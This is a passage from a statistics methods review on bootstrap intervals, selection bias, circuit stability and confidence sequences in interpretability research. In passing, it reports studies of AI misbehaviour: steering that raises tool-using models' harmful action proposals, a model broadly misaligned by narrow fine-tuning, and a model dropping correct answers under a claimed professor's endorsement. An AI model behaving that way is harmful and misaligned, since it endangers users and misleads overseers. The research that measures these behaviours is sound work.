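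For the concept-swap test by Gurnee and colleagues, a bootstrap meant to cover new concepts of the same kinds would draw four concepts with replacement within each of the four categories, rebuild the swaps and keep the results for all four functions together. Four concepts per category are very few, though, and in about 6% of resamples at least one category would have no swaps because the same concept was drawn all four times. The interval also can't be calculated from the total number of successes alone, so studies should publish the result of every swap.

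### Prompts within families

All of these methods assume that different items are independent. But France and Belgium may behave alike, and five wordings of the same question almost certainly do. The remedy is to resample whole groups of related items, such as all the wordings of one question, rather than individual items.

Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied models that can call software tools. They added a direction to the activations and measured how often the model proposed a harmful action. Each condition had 800 responses, from 40 scenarios in five languages with four random seeds. Some scenarios were variations on the same request, so the researchers grouped the 40 scenarios into 19 families and resampled the families.

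In Llama-3.1-8B, the intervention raised the rate of harmful proposals by 19.7 percentage points, with an interval from 7.5 to 34.5, a width of 27 points. If the 788 usable comparisons were independent, the interval would be at most about 14 points wide, because each comparison can only be −1, 0 or 1.

Bonás and colleagues acknowledge that these intervals treat the direction as fixed. Each main comparison uses one direction, which counts as a single source here, so resampling scenarios cannot show how much the effect would vary if the direction were estimated from other examples. Measuring that variation would require resampling the construction data and re-estimating the direction each time.

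In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) tested whether attention heads selected on strings of symbols also matter when a model weighs written reports for and against a claim. Their bootstrap resampled at two levels, first drawing from eight subject domains and then drawing sets of reports within each domain. Each set appeared with the question asked both ways round, and the bootstrap kept the two versions together. The design produced 27,648 answers per model, which the researchers explicitly say are not 27,648 independent observations.

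Resampling at both levels usually gives slightly wider intervals than resampling only the larger unit. The average for each larger unit already contains noise from the smaller units sampled within it, so resampling those as well counts some of that noise again. Suppose twelve countries have five prompts each, with a variance of 0.04 between countries and 0.08 between prompts within a country. The variance of the mean is (0.04 + 0.08/5)/12 = 0.0047. Resampling the prompts as well adds about 0.0011, which makes the standard error roughly a tenth larger. With few items, bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow, and the extra width partly offsets this.

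Li and colleagues gave no sampling interval for some results. Three of their four ways of ordering the symbols allow only one prompt for each count, so running the model with five seeds repeats the same calculation. An interval computed from those runs would measure variation in how the computer ran the calculation, not variation across prompts.

The choice of resampling unit sometimes makes little difference. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* compared two patches on 500 questions about bar charts. In one of the models, patching the image region around the changed top of a bar restored 0.455 more of the original preference than patching the unchanged part of the bar. The interval was 0.430 to 0.478 when resampling questions and 0.431 to 0.478 when resampling charts. The questions came from a pool of 500 charts, so most charts probably contributed only one or two. The study also subtracted the two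 effects within each question, which cancels the part due to the target.

When families differ in size, we must also choose how to weight them. Bonás and colleagues average over responses, so a family with more scenarios counts for more. Weighting every family equally would estimate a slightly different quantity. The chart study reports both versions, and they agree to within 0.004.

Clustering also matters when a model writes many answers to the same prompt. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied a model that became broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad advice. Removing a small set of directions from the activations during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. The 2,100 answers behind the 27.7% came from 83 groups of prompts, so its interval runs from 21.3% to 34.6%, about 3.5 times as wide as it would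 be if the answers were independent.

| Study | Observations | Resampled units | Not covered by the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonás and colleagues | 800 responses per condition | 19 scenario families | Estimating the direction, choosing its strength, judging errors |
| Li and colleagues | 27,648 answers per model | 8 domains, then sets of reports | Selecting the heads |
| *Inside VLM Chart Reading* | 500 questions per condition | Questions or charts | Other chart styles |
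| Nadaf | 2,100 answers | 83 prompt groups | Other base models |
| Tieman and Markou | 703 pairs of models | 38 models | Other prompts and benchmark questions |

None of the intervention studies in the table uses the item bootstrap for pairs, because their main results have one source per condition. Yavuz resampled pairs of chains but did not adjust for chains that appear in more than one pair. The intervention literature has good examples of clustering on one side of the pair but few of clustering on both.

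### Comparing two interventions

Suppose the researcher patches the twelve countries at two layers and finds mean effects of 0.50 and 0.40 logits, each with a standard error of 0.085. The intervals, 0.33 to 0.67 and 0.23 to 0.57, overlap heavily. But both means come from the same countries, so a sample with unusually responsive countries raises both. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.085 × √(2 × 0.1) = 0.038. The interval for the difference is 0.03 to 0.17, which excludes zero.

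The bootstrap accounts for this automatically if both means come from the same resample. One draws the countries once, computes both means from that draw and records their difference. Drawing separate samples for the two layers would give a standard error of 0.12 and hide the difference. Tieman and Markou follow the same rule when they compare two predictors of shared errors, and note that checking whether two intervals overlap does not test the difference.

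### Ratios with small denominators

Normalised effects are harder to bootstrap because a resample can have a denominator near zero. If the denominator is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.05, about 2% of resamples have a negative denominator, which reverses the sign of the ratio. Others have a denominator so small that the ratio becomes very large. The ends of a percentile interval depend on these resamples.

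Li and colleagues encountered this problem with a transfer ratio. It divides the effect of heads selected on one task by the effect of heads selected on the target task, after subtracting the effect of random heads from each. They computed the ratio only if the model responded to the evidence by at least 0.01 logits and the denominator exceeded 0.05. They also withheld the interval if more than 5% of the resamples failed either condition. In GPT-2, nine of twelve ratios met both conditions, but they withheld the intervals for three of those nine.

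Nadaf reports a ratio only when the interval for its denominator excludes zero. This rule and the practice of discarding failed resamples both prevent absurd results, but they change what an average over the remaining ratios describes. The denominator is small when even heads selected on the target task have little effect, so Nadaf's rule leaves out the hardest cases. Discarding failed resamples similarly restricts an interval to resamples with a large enough denominator. Reporting separate intervals for the numerator and denominator avoids both problems.

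### Too few items

The bootstrap can't show variation that the sample doesn't contain. Bonás and colleagues used 2,560 responses from eleven scenario families to decide which layer to edit. For one model, only two of the responses were unsafe, and both came from the same family. A resample of eleven families misses that family with probability (10/11)¹¹ = 35%, which leaves the accuracy score undefined. This happened in 3,491 of 10,000 resamples. The rest all contained the same two unsafe responses. An interval from those resamples may look narrow, but it rests on a single family, as the paper warns.

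The same study also used languages as the items, estimating a direction in each of five languages and applying it in the other four. In two of the three models, the directions increased harmful proposals in all 20 pairs. This is strong evidence about these five languages but weaker evidence about languages in general, because the 20 pairs come from only five items and are far from independent. The study's test of a sixth language, Arabic, adds useful evidence, although it covers only eleven scenarios.

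The number of items needed depends on the data. Simulations by Davezies and colleagues suggest that the two-way bootstrap can work very well with as few as five items per side. Gueyap Kounga's intervals, which were for a more complicated estimate, still contained the true value slightly less often than intended with 200. With twelve countries, the estimated standard error will often be off by about 20%, and a normal or percentile interval ignores this uncertainty. A simple adjustment is to multiply the bootstrap standard error by 2.20, the value from the t distribution with eleven degrees of freedom, instead of 1.96. For a standard error of 0.085, this widens the interval from ±0.17 to ±0.19 logits.

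The jackknife gives a useful second opinion. It leaves out one item at a time, together with all its pairs, and recomputes the statistic. If θ(i) is the result without item i and θ̄ is the average of these results, then

SE² = ((M − 1)/M) × Σ (θ(i) − θ̄)²

In the twelve-country example, this gives about 0.089 on average, a little above the correct 0.085 because it counts the pair noise roughly twice. In Tieman and Markou's data, the jackknife and bootstrap interval widths agreed to within about 11% on every benchmark. The jackknife also takes only twelve recalculations and shows which country affects the estimate most. If the mean effect falls from 0.50 to 0.20 logits without France, the researcher should report that regardless of the interval.

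## What changes when components are selected, or testing stopped, after seeing results?

The intervals described so far assume that the researcher chose the component and the number of runs before seeing any effects. In practice, she may measure every attention head and report the largest effect, or keep adding prompts until a result looks clear. Both habits make effects look larger or more certain than they are.

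### The largest of many noisy effects

Suppose two heads each have a true effect of 0.3 logits, and each measurement is too high or too low by 0.1 with equal probability. The four equally likely results are (0.4, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2), (0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.2). The larger measurement is 0.4 in three cases and 0.2 in one, so it averages 0.35. Neither measurement is biased, but picking the larger one overestimates the effect by 0.05 on average.

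The bias grows with the number of candidates. If 144 heads have equal true effects and the noise is normally distributed, the largest measurement is on average 2.6 standard errors too high. If the true effects differ, part of the top head's measured lead is real. When effects and errors are both normal, the real fraction equals the reliability on average. For example, if the true effects and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.05 logits, the reliability is 0.5. The top head then measures about 0.19 logits above the average head, but its true lead is only about 0.09.

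A bootstrap that resamples prompts and recomputes the effect of this same head does not correct the inflated estimate. Every resample draws on the prompts that happened to favour the head, so the results centre on the inflated value. If the heads' effects average zero, the interval is about 0.19 ± 0.10, and such intervals contain the true effect only about 55% of the time. If none of the 144 heads had any effect, the top head's interval would still exclude zero in 97% of studies.

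In statistics, double dipping means using the same data to choose a question and to answer it. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of the subject, points out that introductory textbooks often teach p-values alongside selection procedures that make those p-values invalid.

### Selecting on one set of items and measuring on another

The simplest remedy is to choose the head with one set of prompts and estimate its effect with another. The chance variation that favored the head during selection doesn't carry over to the new prompts, so the estimate is unbiased, though each step has less data. When pairs share items, the researcher has to hold out items instead of pairs. In the country experiment, using six countries for selection and the other six for estimation gives 30 ordered pairs for each step, and she has to drop the 72 pairs that mix the two groups.

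Cross-fitting uses every item for both selection and measurement. A researcher selects a head on half A of the items and measures it on half B, then selects on B and measures on A, and averages the two results. If she selects different heads on the two halves, the average describes the selection procedure and not any one head.

She can also repeat the selection inside each bootstrap resample and record which head wins. A head that wins in 95% of resamples is a much safer choice than one that wins in 20%. To estimate the bias, she can take the winning head's effect in each resample, subtract the same head's effect in the original data, and average the differences. Subtracting this estimate from the result removes only part of the bias, about 71% if no head has any effect, because the estimate is calculated as if the noisy original effects were the true ones.

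A scan in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* by Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) shows why the held-out step matters. They studied questions that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered correctly until the prompt claimed that a Stanford professor endorsed a wrong option. They patched in activations from the prompt without this claim and measured how much of the right answer's lead returned. The scan covered 144 sites (six layers by 24 token positions) in 33 cases where the answer had changed and 33 matched controls.

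The scan found more restoration in the changed cases than in the controls. Patching the selected sites together gave a negative difference, and so did selecting sites on some cases and testing them on others. Neither test reproduced the scan's positive difference, but the negative values don't show that the mechanism is weaker in the changed cases, because the scores were clipped and the denominators differed between the groups.

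Another of their tests only partly used cross-fitting. It chose candidate layers using other cases, but then picked the best layer and position within each case, which again selects on that case's own noise. This inflates restoration in the controls too, but comparing against them removes the bias only if it is equally large in both groups.

Other studies separated selection from testing more fully. Huang ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a discovery set, and the ranking correlated at 0.974 with the one on held-out data, which leaves little room for selection bias. The top five heads from the discovery set had a larger effect on held-out data than random or layer-matched sets (p = 0.001 for each comparison, the lowest value that 1,000 random draws allow). *ObserverBench* (2026) ranked 784 heads by their attention patterns, ablated the top 32, and kept eight based on the lower end of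 each head's bootstrap interval. This criterion favours heads with precisely estimated effects over heads with a few lucky prompts. It then confirmed the eight on 256 separate prompts against matched controls.

Selection can also use a criterion that doesn't involve the outcome. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer to edit by how well it represented the hint on development data, without looking at any intervention's effect. When a search does use effects, the null comparison should repeat the search, since the best of many useless sets will also look good. Li and colleagues repeated the search in their null comparison when studying how models weigh written evidence. They screened 192 heads one at a time, kept the best 48 as candidates, and then built a set by adding heads one by one.

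### How much do discovered circuits change?

Selection is harder when the aim is to find a whole circuit. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. A typical discovery method scores every edge on each prompt, averages each edge's scores and keeps the edges with the largest averages.

Méloux and colleagues traced how noise passes through these steps. They found that an edge's exact effect varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Computing exact effects for every edge is too slow for larger models, so most researchers use edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This assumes the output changes linearly with the activation. The standard deviation of EAP scores often exceeded their mean. A variant called EAP-IG averages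 the gradient over many steps between the corrupted and the clean input.

Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation across prompts equals the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 10% of the mean. But many edges have similar scores, so a small change in the average can change whether an edge is included in the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each of three tasks, ran EAP-IG on each dataset and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The tasks were supplying the name in the sentence about John and Mary, completing a date range with a later year, and choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two 20-edge circuits that share 10 edges have an index of 10/30 = 0.33. They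 also compared circuits from newly generated datasets and from paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Later year | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
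| Name | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Name | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Name | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Verb | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| Verb | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
| Verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Only GPT-2 small's circuit for the verb task meets this threshold. Overlap is also a poor guide to whether a circuit is right. The two Llama models' verb circuits were among the more stable, yet they gave a different answer from the full model on at least three quarters of prompts.

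The fixed threshold of 0.8 is harder for small circuits to meet. If two circuits of six edges differ in one edge, their overlap is 5/7 = 0.71, while for circuits of 100 edges it would be 0.98. Across various settings, the name circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 edges, so their size probably explains some of the low overlap on that task.

The paper interprets the higher overlap for new datasets and paraphrases as a sign that the general mechanism is fairly robust to prompt changes, but the overlap may have another cause. Two bootstrap resamples should differ about as much as two new samples of the same size from the same source. Here the circuit error also changed, from 0.66 to 0.15 for Llama-3.2-1B on the name task, so the datasets probably differed in some other way.

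The method's settings also mattered. On the later-year task, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with an overlap of 0.086 but similar errors, 0.19 and 0.20, so the error gives no reason to prefer either circuit. When Méloux and colleagues varied several settings at once in GPT-2 small, 464 edges appeared in at least one of 330 circuits, but only four edges in their list of the most frequent ones appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A researcher who tries several settings and reports the best-looking circuit is also selecting after seeing results, even if she never changes the data.

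One response is to build resampling into the discovery method. *Certified Circuits* (2026) runs any discovery algorithm on random subsets of the data, which gives provable guarantees of stability.

### Three kinds of variance, with different remedies

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for the causes of this instability. They distinguish three kinds of variance. Resampling variance occurs when new prompts of the same form give a different circuit, and rephrasing variance occurs when rewording the prompts gives a different circuit. Sample-wise variance occurs when a circuit that works on average scores very badly on some prompts.

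To address resampling variance, they propose a better score, CEAP. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient, even if the activation changed where the output was insensitive to it. CEAP instead multiplies each small change by the gradient at that step and adds up the products. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps, when the gradient is 4, and rises to 1 in the second, when the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × (4 + 0)/2 = 2, while CEAP gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0, which is right because the change had no effect. They prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always ranks the branches by how much each changes the output, while EAP-IG can get the order wrong.

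CEAP and EAP-IG were tested on three tasks in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, circuits were compared across four sets of 1,000 prompts drawn from about 10,000. CEAP improved stability, as its circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. CEAP's circuits did not consistently reproduce the model's behaviour better.

A better score can't remove rephrasing variance if the model uses different edges for different sentence forms. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on the verb task in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence form, with almost no overlap between the groups' circuits. In one test, they applied the circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" to the prompt "The teachers the parent". The two prompts' circuits had 712 and 754 edges but shared only about 164. On the second prompt, the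 full model gave plural verbs 0.12 more probability than singular verbs, but the first prompt's circuit gave singular verbs 0.22 more.

This result may be compatible with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. They averaged over whole datasets before selecting edges, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts with quite different grammar. An average over several sentence forms can be stable even if it describes none of them well.

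Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because there are countless ways to phrase a task. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible, but the experiments support only the weaker claim. They show that the circuits for several familiar tasks differ between templates, but they can't rule out a task or model in which the circuits converge.

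Training models with mostly zero weights didn't make circuits for different templates overlap more. On a task about closing quotation marks in code, the overlap was 0.31 to 0.34 in these sparse models and 0.37 to 0.38 in ordinary ones. Among the sparse models, those with fewer nonzero weights had more overlap between circuits for different templates, but also more between circuits for different tasks. These models may have been reusing the same few components for unrelated tasks.

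Variance across samples mostly comes from small denominators, as with normalised recovery. Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − circuit's response / full model's response|. They saw values around 20, mainly on prompts where the full model barely responded, even though the raw gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on those prompts. They too recommend summing the responses across prompts before dividing, instead of averaging the ratios.

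### Stopping when the result looks good

Repeated testing causes a bias similar to that from selection. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value if the researcher looks once. If she looks after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, she will report an effect about 19% of the time when the true effect is zero.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks the results. The researcher first specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, such as normalised recovery clipped to that range. The claim is then about the mean score over both distributions, which is the estimand.

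If she fixes the number of runs n in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with an error probability of at most δ:

half-width = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence, n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 738 runs. The number is large because the formula makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and so covers the largest possible variance. If the scores had a standard deviation of only 0.1, the usual normal formula would give 16 runs.

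A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each n, that all contain the true value with a probability of at least 95%. One way to build it is to divide the 5% among all possible looks, with

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. Being able to stop at any time requires more runs. With δₙ in Hoeffding's formula, the half-width is 0.109 after 738 runs and doesn't reach 0.05 until about 4,170 runs.

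Betting sequences lower the price by using the observed variance. To test whether the mean could be m, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and multiplies it after each run by

1 + λ(score − m)

The gambler sets the bet λ before seeing the score. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20. The researcher can therefore reject any m for which the money reaches 20 units. If every score is 0.97, a bet of 0.5 against m = 0.90 multiplies the money by 1.035 per run, and it reaches 20 after 88 runs. The Hoeffding sequence needs almost 2,000 runs to reject 0.90. In Asiaee's experiments, betting reduced the number of runs by a factor of 10 to 30.

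Asiaee applied both to circuits in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run. The table shows how many runs it took to establish a mean recovery of at least 0.90 or 0.95, with a limit of 2,000:

| Heads in circuit | Mean recovery | Hoeffding, 0.90 | Betting, 0.90 | Betting, 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | not reached | 110 | 840 |
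| 7 | 0.959 | not reached | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 1,954 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The Hoeffding sequence did not establish 0.95 for any circuit. After 2,000 runs, its half-width was about 0.070, compared with 0.005 for the betting sequence. The three-head circuit's high recovery suggests that the other ten heads add little, but this is hard to judge because clipping hides any overshoot.

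The certified value also depends on which interventions the researcher includes. Asiaee compressed a small image classifier by removing half of the 512 units in one layer, keeping those whose activations varied most. Asiaee then swapped activations between images and checked whether the compressed and original networks gave the same answer. The two networks agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% when it was 50%.

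A researcher may also want to concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail. Suppose 10% of the interventions covered by the claim are severe and fail half the time, while the rest never fail, for a true failure rate of 5%. If she makes half her runs severe, 25% of all her runs fail. To correct this, she weights each run by its type's share of the interventions covered by the claim, divided by that type's share of her runs. Severe runs get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and the weighted failure rate is 0.25 × 0.2 = 5%. Asiaee keeps the weights from becoming too large by always drawing a fixed share of runs from the original distribution.

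Adaptive sampling added complexity but brought little benefit in the experiments. Ordinary random sampling took a median of 88 runs to show that a poor compressed network fell below 70% agreement, while a sampler that learned from past failures took 118. Certifying a good network took a median of 1,217 runs with random sampling and 3,800 with the adaptive sampler. Each median comes from only five random seeds.

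In 500 simulated studies that checked the result after every ten runs, the 95% betting confidence sequence contained the true value 96.6% of the time, so repeated checking did not push coverage below the intended 95%.

### Independent draws from what?

These guarantees require every run to use a fresh, independent draw of the input. Random sampling from a fixed pool meets this requirement only for claims about that pool. In the country experiment, a researcher could draw 738 pairs at random, with replacement, from the 132 and report the mean recovery to within 0.05. Running all 132 pairs once would be better, because it gives the exact mean over the pool. Neither approach measures how much the mean would change with twelve other countries.

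Suppose recovery has a source variance and a target variance of 0.01 each and a pair variance of 0.02. For a claim about countries in general, the standard error is √(0.02/12 + 0.02/132) = 0.043, or about ±0.08 at 95% confidence. Drawing 100,000 pairs from the pool gives ±0.004 by Hoeffding's formula. That interval is valid for these twelve countries but about 20 times too narrow for countries in general. Betting sequences have the same limitation and reach the misleading precision with fewer draws.

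Using two new countries for every run would make the runs independent, but 738 runs would need 1,476 countries. Researchers can often generate that many prompts. If items come in groups, such as several wordings of one question, researchers can average the score within each group and treat each group as one draw. The item bootstrap is more practical when there are few items, because Hoeffding's formula gives a half-width of 0.39 with twelve groups.

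The same question applies to the GPT-2 circuits. Researchers usually build prompts for the John and Mary task by filling names, places and objects into a few templates. Thousands of such prompts can establish the mean for those templates, but Wu and colleagues' results are a good reason not to assume it holds for others. A simple check is to repeat the analysis with different templates. If the two intervals are far apart, the sampled prompts did not represent the wider population.

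### Testing many components at once

A researcher who tests 144 heads at the 5% level should expect about seven false positives if none of the heads has an effect. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate, δ = 5%, by the number of tests, K, so that all K intervals simultaneously contain their true values with probability at least 95%. This guarantee covers the interval for any head she selects, even if she chooses it after seeing the results.

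Correcting for K comparisons increases the number of runs needed per component only with the logarithm of K. For a half-width of 0.05, Hoeffding's formula requires 738 runs for one head and 1,732 runs per head for 144 heads. Testing all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small would take 2,816 runs per edge, or 91 million in total, which would be hard to run. The correction widens the interval but doesn't move its centre, so the top head's estimate is still too high.

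Bonferroni is strict when the aim is to list promising components. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives in the list to a chosen rate q. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most kq/K, where K is the number of components tested, and reports the first k components. With 144 heads and q = 0.1, she can report ten heads if the tenth p-value is at most 0.0069, and on average no more than about 10% of the heads in such a list should be false positives. The standard guarantee holds for independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Asiaee uses Bonferroni for now, but suggests replacing it with a version of Benjamini–Hochberg that works with betting sequences.

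Corrections also raise the number of random controls a study needs. With k controls, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(k + 1), so passing a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/144 takes at least 2,879 controls per head. Selecting heads on separate data avoids the need for these extra controls. Huang chose five heads on the discovery set and tested their average effect on held-out data, so there was one comparison with each kind of control instead of 144. A p-value of 0.001 was therefore strong evidence without correction for the other heads.
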